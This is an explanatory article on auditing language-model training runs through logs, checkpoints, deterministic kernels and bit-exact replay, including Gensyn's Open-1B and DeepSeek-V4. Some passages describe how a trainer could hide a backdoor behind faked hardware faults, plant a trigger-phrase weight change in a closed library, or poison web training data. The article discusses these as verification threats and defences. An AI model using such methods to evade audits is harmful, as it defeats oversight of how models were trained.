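To explain a corrupted step, the trainer would need to have logged each chip's checksums at the time, which chip did which part of the work, and the results of any replay. If the trainer noticed the fault late, it could return to a checkpoint from before the fault and repeat the steps on healthy chips. If it kept the corrupted weights instead, nobody could replay that step without the faulty chip, and the verifier would have to accept a gap in the chain. A dishonest trainer could pass off a deliberate change as a hardware fault, and a handful of such gaps could be enough to hide a backdoor.

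### Decisions made during the run

For OPT-175B, Meta planned to raise the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps and then lower it steadily. But the loss sometimes shot up instead of falling. When it did, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. They chose the checkpoint by looking at the size of the signals in the network's last layer and at a scaling factor that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero.

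Early in the run, they also reduced the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. They replaced AdamW with the simplest optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they changed back. They reset the scaling factor by hand and installed a newer version of Megatron, the software that split the model's matrices among the GPUs.

A new run of OPT-175B from the original settings would probably diverge at different steps because of rounding differences. Its engineers could copy Meta's changes at the same step numbers, but Meta made those changes in response to problems that the new run might not have. If the engineers responded to their own run's problems instead, they would be following a different training procedure from Meta's.

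Other teams changed the data or the model itself. When the loss spiked during Falcon's training, the engineers resumed from a checkpoint before the spike and skipped the next billion tokens. A list of the prepared data would therefore include text that the model was not trained on. Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model describes a policy of starting to train and making changes along the way. When loss spikes appeared after about 70,000 steps, the team tried stricter limits on updates, rebuilt the optimizer's averages and tried another optimizer. None of this worked, so the team changed the model's architecture. To connect the checkpoints before and after that change, a verifier would need the program that converted one into the other.

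Developers also change runs that are going well. Meta had few loss spikes with Llama 3, but during training it increased the shares of mathematical and non-English text, added newer web pages and reduced the share of text it had come to consider low quality. Its account of these changes gives no step numbers. Ai2's report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes ending the main learning-rate schedule of a 32-billion-parameter model early, at 5.5 trillion tokens. Ai2 then ran the next stage twice with the data in different orders and averaged the two sets of weights. Meta also averaged several checkpoints to produce the final pretrained Llama 3 model. No training step produces an averaged model, so the log has to identify the checkpoints that went into it. The verifier can then repeat the averaging with little computation.

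Code changes are easy to miss in a log. ByteDance installs urgent fixes immediately, but holds less important updates until the next failure, or for 24 hours by default. A restart after a hardware fault may therefore also introduce new code. After manual restarts, engineers sometimes go back several steps and check that the new code produces exactly the same losses as the old code. This check is effectively a replay, although matching losses do not guarantee that every weight matches.

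To replay a manual change, the verifier needs the exact step, the old and new settings, the code version and the checkpoint from which training resumed. The engineer's reason for the change isn't needed for the replay, but it may matter to someone judging the developer's conduct. The log should also include abandoned branches, because a trainer could try several versions and keep the one it liked, and because they count towards the total computation. In the Gemini 2.5 run, about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging the model.

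### Engineering logs as evidence

Meta's on-call engineers kept the OPT logbook while trying to keep the run going. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) explains that Meta published the logbook to help other researchers build on the work and to disclose how much computing and human effort the run took. The logbook includes embarrassing events. One entry, quoted in a Hacker News thread opened by nharada, says that the cloud provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster". Such details make the logbook more believable as an account of daily work, but the engineers did not write it to prove that they had recorded every update.

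Simple comparisons reveal gaps in the published accounts. Lockwood notes in *OPT-175B* that the logbook's dates span 63 days, although one of the engineers said the run lasted 56. Sources also differ on whether it used 992 or 1,024 GPUs. At the highest speed Meta reported, 992 GPUs would need about 34 days to do the stated amount of computing. Failures and abandoned attempts could easily explain the remaining time, but a verifier checking for undeclared training would need a record of that time.

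Published summaries also contain mistakes. Meta's table for Llama 3 lists 148 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the 419 total, when the correct figure is 35.3%. The counts add up to 419, so the error is probably in the percentage. Wan and colleagues cite Llama 3's average of 2.78 hours between interruptions as the time between hardware failures, although it also counts interruptions from planned maintenance and software bugs. Their introduction gives 38,236 failures with clear error signals, but the entries in their table add up to 39,687. These errors look innocent, but an outsider needs the underlying logs to correct them.

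The underlying logs can also be incomplete. The Falcon team found that many web-based monitoring tools keep only a sample of the measurements, which can hide a sudden spike in the loss. The records behind the Olmo-core report vary by experiment in which settings and raw logs they include. Marin wrote its retrospective on an earlier, 8-billion-parameter model after the run and warns that the account may contain minor inaccuracies.

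An ordinary log can be edited later. A commenter in the Hacker News thread noticed that Meta's engineers had added new entries to the top of a document. Outsiders could keep copies and notice further changes only after Meta published the logbook in May 2022, four months after the run ended. ByteDance stores every code change in a database, which helps its engineers trace problems, but the company controls the database. A trainer could protect its log from later editing by publishing a hash of each day's entries, and Liu and Sharma's signed log serves a similar purpose. Neither method stops an engineer from writing a false entry.

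Checkpoints let a verifier test individual log entries. Suppose engineers logged that they halved the learning rate at step 40,000. A verifier could replay the following steps with both the old and the new rate and see which result is closer to the next checkpoint. For *OLMo* (2024), Ai2 released more than 500 checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps, along with the training metrics and tools that show which data was used at each step. Unless the replay is exact, 1,000 steps is a long interval for this test because rounding differences have time to grow.

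ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint at every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%, but these checkpoints are for recovering from failures, and keeping them all would take a lot of storage. If each weight and its two optimizer averages take 32 bits each, one checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model occupies about 4.9 terabytes. A thousand such checkpoints would fill about 2% of the 240-petabyte storage system that Meta used for Llama 3.

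## DeepSeek-V4 and the effort to make training deterministic

When training software is deterministic, an honest replay on the same setup returns exactly the recorded bits, so the verifier needs no tolerance. The Chinese company DeepSeek explains how it built such software in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger of the two V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks called experts. DeepSeek wanted repeatable arithmetic for debugging, studying unstable runs and getting consistent results in post-training, which are reasons a developer has even if no one audits it.

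### Finding faults in a run

Engineers who suspect a fault often repeat the training and compare the losses and gradient sizes of the two runs. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues point out in *OpGuard* that these figures are noisy and that one faulty operation among millions barely affects them. Their method instead compares the runs bit by bit. If the two runs should match exactly, engineers can inspect the first operation whose output differs.

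Determinism also helps engineers investigate loss spikes like those that interrupted OPT-175B. They can return to a checkpoint from before the spike, repeat the same steps while taking more measurements, and see the same spike. Without determinism, rounding differences might move the spike to another step or prevent it. Another use, listed by AMD, is regression testing, in which engineers check that a software update has not changed the results.

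### Batch invariance

A kernel is batch-invariant if its output for a token is the same, bit for bit, regardless of the token's position in the batch or what else the batch contains. A deterministic kernel may lack this property. On a public AI service, the batch depends on how many other people are sending requests, so a user can get different answers to the same question even if every kernel is deterministic.

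Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect by giving a 235-billion-parameter model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The program always chose the most probable token, so it made no random choices, but it still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

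To fix matrix multiplication, the lab used one kernel configuration for every batch size, which ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Attention was harder. To generate a token, the model has to combine information from all the earlier tokens, and a chip does this faster by dividing them among several cores. In ordinary programs, the number of pieces depends on the load. With 1,000 earlier tokens, a program might use four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and two pieces of 500 on a busy one, and the rounded sums could differ. The lab kept the size of the pieces constant instead. If each piece holds up to 256 tokens, 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

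With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the lab's modified version of vLLM, a widely used program, and 26 seconds with the original.

### DeepSeek-V4's kernels

DeepSeek uses two attention kernels when the model generates text. The first gives each text to a single core, which adds up the contributions of all the earlier tokens in a fixed order. This is efficient while every core has a text, but on a chip with 100 cores, 110 texts would take two rounds, and the second would leave 90 cores idle. For that last round, DeepSeek switches to a second kernel, which spreads each text over several cores. It adds the contributions in the same order as the first, so both kernels return the same bits. The cores exchange partial results through fast on-chip memory, which keeps the delay small.

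For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's library with its own, DeepGEMM. Programmers often speed up small batches with split-k, which divides each long sum among several cores. DeepSeek gave up split-k in most cases because it breaks batch invariance. The company reports that other optimisations made its kernels at least as fast as split-k in most major cases.

In the backward pass, the main obstacle to determinism is atomic additions. To avoid them, DeepSeek gives each core its own area of memory for the attention gradients, then adds the gradients together in a fixed order when the cores have finished.

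The experts cause a different problem because they are on different chips. Several chips may send results to the same chip at once, and the order in which they reserve space in its memory can affect the order of addition. DeepSeek's program works out the order of the tokens on each sending chip in advance and gives each sender a separate area of the receiving chip's memory. One small matrix multiplication, with only 24 outputs, still needs split-k for small batches. The program stores its partial sums separately, and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order.

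DeepSeek also had to control the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. DeepSeek turned off shortcuts that trade accuracy for speed and matched the simplification rules of TileLang, the language it uses for many kernels, to those of NVIDIA's compiler. A TileLang kernel can then return the same bits as a hand-written one, so engineers can check one against the other.

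The kernels cover pretraining, post-training and inference. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the overall slowdown minimal and the attention kernels' slowdown negligible, but gives no percentage for either. An outsider replaying a training step would have to match the random numbers as well as the setup, because DeepSeek rounds some gradients up or down at random before sending them between chips.

A verifier with fewer chips than the trainer would face a further difficulty, because ordinary data loaders group the text differently when the number of GPUs changes. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a data loader that keeps the combined batch identical, as long as the data recipe stays the same. Even with this loader, the order in which the GPUs add their gradients can change.

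### The cost of a fixed order in the backward pass

*DASH* measured how much gradients vary when the order of addition is not fixed, by running the same attention backward pass ten times. The largest deviation in a gradient averaged 0.00024 when every token could attend to every other, and 0.00049 when each token could attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. Both are far larger than the one-bit changes that made Summers and Dinneen's networks diverge. With a fixed order, the deviation was zero.

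The 37.9% loss of throughput that *DASH* found in the worst case comes mainly from waiting. In the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a popular attention program, many cores contribute to the same gradient and must add their parts in turn, so a core that finishes early sits idle until its turn. *DASH* rearranges the work so that fewer cores need to add to the same gradient at once. With three cores and three blocks of text, for example, the first core takes the blocks in the order 1, 2, 3, the second in the order 2, 3, 1 and the third in the order 3, 1, 2, so no two cores work on the same block at the same time.

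On NVIDIA's H800 chips, the new schedules made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. Even if the largest slowdown and the largest speedup came in the same configuration, the pass would run at about 80% of its nondeterministic speed. But attention is only part of a training step. In tests of a whole layer, including the forward pass, the new schedules saved an average of about 5%, which the researchers say matches their experience of training on thousands of GPUs. They also expect fixing the other operations to add little overhead, because large training batches seldom need split-k.

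In October 2026, NVIDIA published an account of deterministic pretraining with Megatron Core, its training software. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) lists Megatron Core among systems that produce identical results when the same configuration is run again, but not when the work is divided differently. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeatable experiments, shows the settings that Megatron's deterministic mode can require. The user removes FlashAttention-3, forbids nondeterministic algorithms, makes the GPUs combine their results around a ring and sets a fixed working memory for NVIDIA's matrix library. Anyone replaying such a run would need these settings as well as the trainer's code.

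### Two programs in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers usually generate the model's answers with one program and train on them with another, because the best way to divide the work differs between the two tasks. The generating program computes a probability for each possible token and picks one at random according to these probabilities. The training program later recomputes the chosen token's probability to work out how to change the weights.

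In the simplest method, the program updates the weights θ after generating an answer y by

θ′ = θ + η R(y) ∇ log π(y),

where η is the learning rate, R(y) is the answer's score and π(y) is the probability that the training program assigns to the answer. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. The formula assumes that the answer came from the same probabilities π. If the generating program computed slightly different probabilities μ, the model is learning from the answers of a slightly different model. The mismatch for one token is

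δ = log π(token) − log μ(token),

which should be zero, since both programs hold the same weights.

Small mismatches matter because they add up over an answer. If δ averaged −0.001 over 5,000 tokens, the training program would assign the whole answer a probability about 150 times lower than the generating program did. The errors do not cancel out, because the generating program tends to pick tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the training program does, making δ negative on average.

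Zhu and colleagues measured the mismatch while training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with vLLM and Megatron. The two programs computed different log-probabilities for 88.2% of the tokens. The typical difference was 65% to 96% as large as the change from one training step. After about 220 steps, training collapsed, and the model's accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. When they made the two programs' results match exactly, the model kept improving for all 300 steps and reached 36.7%.

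They made only one run of each kind, so the experiment shows little about how often such collapses happen. Without exact agreement, developers can still correct for the mismatch by multiplying each token's contribution to the gradient by e^δ, usually with an upper limit. In a similar experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed without such a correction but went smoothly with one. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the correction only delayed the collapse by 20 steps. Applying several corrections together from step 200 prevented the collapse, but made each step take 35% to 47% longer.

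### Matching the two programs bit for bit

Thinking Machines Lab made the two programs agree exactly in September 2025. That November, vLLM (2025) published a script that did the same for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using vLLM to generate text and TorchTitan to train the model. The model earned lower rewards when the two programs used different kernels. As vLLM notes, changing any one kernel in the program can change the output, even if the new kernel is also correct.

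Besides a matching pair of programs, a repeatable run requires the same random choices and the same gradients each time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two separate runs of an 8-billion-parameter model with identical training curves. Deterministic generation slowed the SGLang program by 34.35%. Identical curves are good evidence of repeatability, but a verifier would want identical checkpoints, because logged losses can match for a while after the weights have diverged, as they did in Chang and colleagues' re-runs.

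Batch-invariant kernels are not enough when the two programs use different numbers of GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, tried 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs on an 8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary software gave 12 different answers to each competition problem, and batch-invariant kernels still gave an average of 7.87.

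Their solution is to add numbers in a fixed tree. To add a, b, c and d, for example, the program always computes (a + b) + (c + d). The result is the same, bit for bit, whether one GPU does all the additions or two GPUs each compute one bracket and then combine their results. With the tree, every combination gave the same answer. Generating answers took 22% to 63% longer with this method. In a small reinforcement-learning experiment, it eliminated the mismatch, and the model reached 73% on school mathematics problems, compared with 60% using ordinary software.

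Forcing both programs to follow one order can slow training much more, because each may be unable to divide the work in the way that is fastest for it. When Zhu and colleagues timed one such system, VeXact, training steps took 7 to 11 times as long as with ordinary software. Their own system, Unimatch, doesn't need a common order. Where possible, it has each GPU compute complete outputs, so the program only has to place the results side by side. Elsewhere, it converts partial results to integers, whose sum is the same in any order.

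Attention shows how this works. If x_j is the score that a token gives to the earlier token j, and v_j is the information stored for token j, the output is

Σ e^(x_j − c) v_j / Σ e^(x_j − c).

The number c cancels out in exact arithmetic, but in practice it keeps the exponentials within range. Ordinary programs use a different c for each piece of the text, so the rounding depends on how the program divides the text. Unimatch sets c to the largest score in the current token's block of 128 tokens, which both programs can compute no matter how they divide the rest of the text. It then computes the two sums for each block in floating point and adds the blocks' sums as 64-bit integers.

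For each of the 16.6 billion tokens generated over 300 steps, the two programs computed exactly the same probability. Steps took between 2% less and 4% more time than with the unmodified programs. In one long training step, the training program's peak memory use rose by 21% to 34%.

Unimatch guarantees matching bits only in the forward pass, because that is where the mismatch arises. Its attention gradients still depend on how the training program divides long texts among GPUs. A verifier could expect to reproduce the probabilities exactly, but not the updated weights unless the trainer had also made the backward pass deterministic.

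### Events that software cannot repeat

Deterministic kernels return the same output for the same input, but the inputs to parts of reinforcement learning depend on events that will not repeat exactly. In asynchronous training, for example, one group of machines keeps generating answers while another updates the weights. An answer may begin under one version of the weights and end under the next. The program may also train first on whichever answers finish first, so a slow network connection can change the contents of a batch.

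Live tools add more variation. An AI agent that searches the web during training may find a different page the next day, and a program it tests may time out on a busy machine. People who score answers also change their minds or leave the job. Changing the arithmetic cannot make a second run receive the same pages and scores.

Even the arithmetic is repeatable only while the software and chips stay the same. Unimatch's guarantee, for example, holds only for GPUs that give identical results for each instruction. A verifier checking a run several years later would need an archived copy of the software and suitable old chips, unless the trainer had made the run reproducible across different hardware, as Donaghy and colleagues did.

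### Replaying an update from logged text

A trainer can make an update repeatable, even if the events that produced its data are not, by logging the prompts, generated tokens, tool outputs and scores. If the trainer corrects for the mismatch between the generating and training programs, it also has to log the generating program's probabilities. The verifier can then replay the update from the log, as it would a pretraining step. Zhu and colleagues used recorded answers in this way to compare the speed of different systems on the same work.

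The log can be small compared with the checkpoints. For the 16.6 billion tokens in Zhu and colleagues' run, storing each token and its probability at four bytes each would take about 133 gigabytes. A single checkpoint of a 30-billion-parameter model would take about 360 gigabytes if each weight and its two optimizer averages used four bytes each. Some corrections also need a record of which experts processed each token. This would add about 6.4 terabytes if each token used eight experts in each of 48 layers and each choice took one byte.

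An exact match in the replay is strong evidence that the model learned from this text with these scores. This helps test a claim that the developer never rewarded deception, because replacing a deceptive answer with a harmless one in the log would change the update. The verifier would still have to recognise deception when reading the answers.

The match does not prove that the model wrote the answer. A person or another model could have written it, or the trainer could have edited it before the update. To test whether the model wrote it, the verifier needs the weights that generated the answer and the random numbers that selected its tokens. Because the answer is already in the log, the verifier can compute the probabilities of all its tokens in one pass and check whether the random numbers lead to those tokens. If the kernels are batch-invariant and give the same bits in this pass as in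 ordinary generation, the verifier can check one answer without recreating the rest of the batch.

Even an answer that passes may be one of a thousand that the trainer generated, and the other 999 may be missing from the log. If the trainer had to take its random numbers from a public source and use them in order, it could not keep generating answers until it got one it liked. It would also have to account for every answer it discarded.

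Verifying DeepSeek's post-training would require a longer chain of evidence. DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. It then trains the final model to match the specialists' probabilities on text that the final model generates. To replay this last stage, a verifier would need either the specialists' weights or a record of their probabilities. The verifier would also have to check how DeepSeek trained each specialist, since an undeclared dataset could influence the final model through one of them.

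Tool outputs and human scores are harder to confirm, because the verifier cannot regenerate them. A website could sign the pages it sends, and a rater could sign each score. Without such signatures, the verifier has to trust the trainer that the pages and scores are genuine, even if every update replays perfectly.

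## Open-1B: a language model whose every training step can be replayed

DeepSeek's software makes a replay exact on a matching setup. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model designed so that outsiders could repeat any training step on an ordinary processor, an Apple computer or a consumer graphics card and get bit-for-bit identical results.

The model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Training took 80,957 steps on 48 H100 GPUs, in six machines (nodes) of eight. It lasted 29.5 days, including 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems. Besides the final weights, Gensyn released the training text, the code, a checkpoint from every hundredth step, a hash for every step and a program for replaying steps. The release covers only pretraining, so it does not address the problems of recording rewards and live tools.

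### The same arithmetic on every chip

Donaghy and colleagues built the model with RepOps, Gensyn's library of mathematical operations. Wherever chips would normally differ, RepOps imposes one convention. It adds the terms of each sum in a fixed order, even if a chip has a faster one. It always computes a × b + c in two steps rather than with a single fused instruction, and it computes each random number from the seed and a position. It also makes every chip replace numbers very close to zero with zero, to match the least capable hardware, Apple's GPUs.

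Division can also give different results on different machines. To divide by 6, an ordinary processor divides and rounds once, while NVIDIA's software computes 1/6, rounds it, and then multiplies, which can change the last digit. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the divisor is a power of two, and Open-1B's gradients were averaged over six nodes. Donaghy and colleagues therefore multiply by the same precomputed reciprocal on every machine.

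Most matrix multiplications in the model's layers use 8-bit integers (int8) and add the products as 32-bit integers, which avoids rounding in the sums. Integer sums are the same in any order unless they overflow. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total has room for about 130,000 products, and the longest of these sums in the forward pass has 5,632. Some of the attention gradients, which ordinary programs often sum with atomic additions, go into 64-bit fixed-point totals so that the order of addition doesn't affect the result. The fixed order matters for the remaining operations, such as computing the loss and combining gradients from different GPUs.

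### One stream of text for any cluster

Gensyn's data loader sets the order of the text independently of the number of GPUs. It chooses a source, such as web pages or code, at random according to set proportions, and takes the next document from that source's shuffled list. It joins the documents into one long stream and cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. A seed of 42 and the lists of files determine every choice. The loader also uses a hash of each source's name to shuffle its files. Python's built-in hash of a name can change each time a program starts, so Gensyn used SHA-256 instead.

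The loader assigns the windows to GPUs only after that. With R GPUs, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of m divided by R. With 48 GPUs, for example, GPU 5 receives windows 5, 53 and 101. A smaller cluster would give those windows to different GPUs, but each step would still use the same text.

The program then has to combine the gradients in a fixed order, but the order used by NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, changes with the cluster. When Donaghy and colleagues added the same gradients on one device, the result came within about one part in 100 billion of NCCL's, but it did not match exactly. They replaced NCCL's method with two of their own. Within a node, the GPUs exchange pieces of their gradients without doing any arithmetic, and each then adds the pieces it received in order from GPU 0 to GPU 7. Between nodes, the program adds the totals in pairs. If n₀ to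 n₅ are the totals from the six nodes, it computes

((n₀ + n₁) + (n₂ + n₃)) + (n₄ + n₅).

### The audit of one step

Suppose an auditor wants to check step 41,001. At this stage of the run, each step used 4,718,592 tokens, divided into 288 small batches, or six per GPU. The auditor's one machine does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn:

1. It loads the checkpoint from step 41,000, including the optimizer's averages and the position in the data.
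2. It processes the six small batches that belonged to GPU 0, one after another, and adds up their gradients.
3. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in that node, adding each result to a running total, and then takes the average.
4. It repeats this for the other five nodes and combines the six results in the order shown above.
5. It averages the total, limits the size of the gradient if necessary, and updates the weights with AdamW.
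6. It computes the hashes for the step and compares them with the published ones.

The hashes cover the text, the gradients, the weights and the optimizer's averages, so a match confirms both the inputs and the outputs of the update. To save memory, the program combines the nodes' results as soon as the order allows and moves to disk any that must wait.

The replay has to imitate the original 48 GPUs, because grouping the gradients differently would change the rounding.

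Most steps don't come directly after a checkpoint, so to check step 41,037, for example, the auditor has to start from the checkpoint at step 41,000 and replay 37 steps. Gensyn's report gives no replay times, but they can be estimated from the training speeds. A node of eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens a second without hashing, so one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and about a day for 100 steps. Repeating the whole run on it would take about 2.4 years.

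Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many auditors share the work. The checkpoints divide the run into 810 intervals, so auditors who coordinated could cover the whole run with 810 replays. If each auditor picked an interval at random, full coverage would take about 5,900 replays on average, because towards the end most picks would repeat intervals already checked. Complete coverage would reveal even a single false step, which a random sample would probably miss.

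Since a correct replay matches the original exactly, anyone can confirm a reported mismatch by repeating the same step. False reports of success are harder to notice, because an auditor could copy the published hash without replaying the interval, and nobody would know unless someone else replayed it.

Gensyn also used replay during the training run. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, and each restart began from the latest checkpoint. The team compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from before the interruption. This tested whether the training cluster could reproduce its own results, but not whether a different kind of chip would produce the same bits.

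A replay can also reproduce the interventions made during the run. Meta's engineers decided by hand how to respond to problems with OPT-175B, whereas Gensyn's program automatically skipped five updates when the size of the gradient exceeded 5. It did so twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737. The largest gradient of the run, 7.06 at step 247, did not trigger the rule, probably because the program was still in its warm-up period. An auditor can reproduce this behavior without guessing at the reason, because the replay uses the released code.

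### The cost in speed and quality

Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary PyTorch, using the same architecture and data. On six nodes, the speeds were:

| Program | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, bfloat16 | 1,136,000 | – |
| RepOps, int8 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| RepOps, int8, with a hash at every step | 169,400 | 6.7 times |
| RepOps, bfloat16 | 129,100 | 8.8 times |

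Gensyn's headline figure, a slowdown of about five times, excludes hashing and compares 8-bit with 16-bit arithmetic. When both programs used bfloat16, RepOps was 8.8 times slower on six nodes and 12.2 times slower on one. The gap narrowed with more nodes because communication over a slow network took up a growing share of PyTorch's running time. The slowdown could be larger on a cluster with faster connections.

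At its measured speed, PyTorch would have processed the 400 billion tokens in about four days. Gensyn's run took 27.8 days of active training. Hashing accounted for about 5.5 of those days, at roughly 6 seconds a step, because the program copied the model's state out of the GPUs to compute the hash. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of this delay by hashing on the GPUs. The fixed order of communication between nodes also slowed the run. In a separate test on six nodes, combining one large block of gradients took 2.8 seconds, versus 0.8 seconds with NCCL. The difference was small on two nodes, because the pairing method works best when the number of nodes is a power of two.

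The model's predictions were also worse. By the end of training, its loss was about 0.2 nats (units based on natural logarithms) higher than the bfloat16 version's, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability about 18% lower. The likely cause is the 8-bit arithmetic, since changes in rounding order alone usually have little effect on average loss. Gensyn chose 8-bit arithmetic to make up for some of RepOps's slowness, so making training exactly repeatable probably worsened the predictions indirectly.

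The slowdown also limited how much text Gensyn could train on. Ai2 pretrained OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, on ten times as many tokens as Open-1B. OLMo 2 1B averaged 31.9 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 25.4 for Open-1B.

The need for exact repetition also ruled out some convenient fixes. In an early version, the program learned the spacing between the 8-bit values during training, and the spacing drifted until rounding errors overwhelmed the weights. Rounding up or down at random is a common remedy for instability in low-precision training, but replaying it exactly would have required position-based random numbers inside the optimizer. Gensyn instead recalculated the spacing from the weights at every step, which took about 2% of the step time.

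### How far the audit reaches

Donaghy and colleagues call Open-1B "fully auditable", meaning that anyone can verify every operation on every piece of training data. The release provides the materials for such an audit, but they do not report how many steps outsiders have replayed. Rhyner and colleagues noted in November 2026 that the report includes no replay on a different number of devices, which auditing this run on one machine would require. The design gives good reason to expect that such a replay would match the original, but the evidence would be much stronger if outsiders published results from several kinds of hardware.

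The audit also depends on RepOps, a library that Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. If the library contained a hidden instruction to alter the weights whenever a certain phrase appeared in the text, the original run and the replay would both carry it out, and their hashes would match. To rule this out, auditors need to read the library's source code and build it themselves, or write a second library that follows the same rules. With only a compiled copy, they could compare its results with PyTorch's, but they would have to allow for rounding differences, and that allowance could hide a small deliberate change.

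A replay can expose training text that Gensyn did not declare, since the published text alone would not reproduce the hashes. But it gives no evidence that the declared text was harmless. Two-thirds of the training mix came from DCLM-Baseline, a public collection of web pages, and the rest from collections of educational pages, code and scientific writing. Gensyn relied mainly on filters already applied by the makers of these collections. If someone had planted harmful text on a web page in one of the collections, every step that used the page would still replay perfectly. Auditors could search the published text for it, but with 332 million documents in the collection, they would need some idea of what to look for.

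Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not remove biases from the model, but they argue that it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". That claim is too strong, because knowing what a model was trained on does not reveal everything it learned.

The hashes also cover only the run that produced the released model. In an earlier run, the gradients began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens, and the team changed the program and the model's design to fix this. To calculate the project's total computation, a verifier would need records of that run too.

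Gensyn has a commercial interest in exact replay. In December 2025, it announced that it would sell a digital token for payments on a network where people can contribute computing power and models. It also offers a tool for running finished models with identical results on different hardware. Ortega, Decker and Boneville list paid model use and settling markets among the reasons to use the tool. Everyone who wrote the Open-1B report works for Gensyn, so independent tests of the method's speed and accuracy would be valuable. But the report does include figures unfavorable to the method, such as the 12.2-fold slowdown.

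### Cheaper exactness with 4-bit numbers

A fixed order of addition may not be enough to make results reproducible in the lower-precision number formats that developers are adopting. Rhyner and colleagues note that vendors round the intermediate results of low-precision matrix multiplications differently, so two chips can add the same numbers in the same order and get different results. They say Verde, an earlier Gensyn system for checking outsourced computations, has the same limitation. Their own system, CertiSum, makes the order irrelevant by checking that the intermediate results needed no rounding.

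CertiSum works with MXFP4, in which each number is one of 15 values, such as 0.5, 3 or −6, multiplied by a scale that it shares with 31 neighbours. The scales are powers of two, so every number in a row is a whole multiple of some small unit. If a_k and b_k are the whole numbers for two rows, the chip has to compute the sum of a_k b_k. Its accumulator can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, so the sum needs no rounding in any order if

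Σ |a_k b_k| < 2²⁴.

When all the scales in a row are equal, the whole numbers are no larger than 12 and their products no larger than 144, so sums of up to 116,000 products are safe. If the scales vary widely, the whole numbers can be much larger and the sum may fail the test.

Calculating Σ |a_k b_k| for every output would take about as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum therefore starts with a quick upper bound, the sum of all |a_k| times the largest |b_k|. It computes these figures once per row and reuses them for many outputs. If the quick bound is too high, it tries more precise ones, and if those fail, it recomputes the output exactly. For operations that seldom pass, including attention, it skips the bounds and uses the exact method immediately.

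Exact sums give the same result however they are split, so a replay would not have to copy the trainer's arrangement of GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues tested this by changing the arrangement every 40 steps during a 200-step run. They began with one GPU, then divided the work in four different ways among two or four. At every step, the losses matched those of an uninterrupted run on one GPU. The weights and optimizer averages in the checkpoints also matched. With ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, the losses diverged at step 41, just after the first change, and later differed by up to 4.2%.

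CertiSum's slowdown relative to inexact 4-bit arithmetic reached 60.5% at the larger input sizes and 77.3% at the smaller ones. At the larger sizes, it was as fast as ordinary bfloat16 training or up to 1.24 times faster. A trainer who switched from bfloat16 could therefore gain exactness without losing speed at those sizes, but would give up much of the time that 4-bit training normally saves. In profiling tests, steps took 16% to 22% longer on source code than on educational web pages, mainly because of extra checking and exact recomputation.

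These results come from experiments on at most four GPUs, with speeds measured only on AMD chips. Each run that compared AMD with NVIDIA processed 819,200 tokens, about 1/500,000 of the number used to train Open-1B. The results make it plausible that exact training could take much less computing time than Gensyn's, but nobody has yet shown this in a full pretraining run.

### The comparison with reproducible software

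Programmers already use exact repetition to check ordinary software. A program has a reproducible build if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets an identical file. Developers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, and of several similar projects have worked towards this for years, because otherwise an attacker who controlled the build computer could secretly add code that isn't in the source.

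Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues for the same standard in AI. Copyleft licences require people who distribute a program to provide its source code, on the assumption that the source produces the program. Publishing a model's weights, code and data doesn't provide the same assurance, because an ordinary rebuild produces different weights. Hatta notes that even the most demanding level of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires developers to release raw data, checkpoints and logs, does not guarantee that a rebuild will match.

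A participant in an Open Source Initiative forum thread, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, objected that nobody was rebuilding open models such as OLMo or Pythia from scratch, and that retraining would take time and money without producing an identical system. Hatta answers that exact repetition is a "tractable engineering problem" and not a fundamental limit. The paper's evidence comes mostly from running finished models, along with earlier work that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. Open-1B and CertiSum provide more direct support because both concern the training of language models. But they do not remove the objection about time and money, since repeating all of Open-1B's training at the original speed would occupy 48 H100s for about four weeks.

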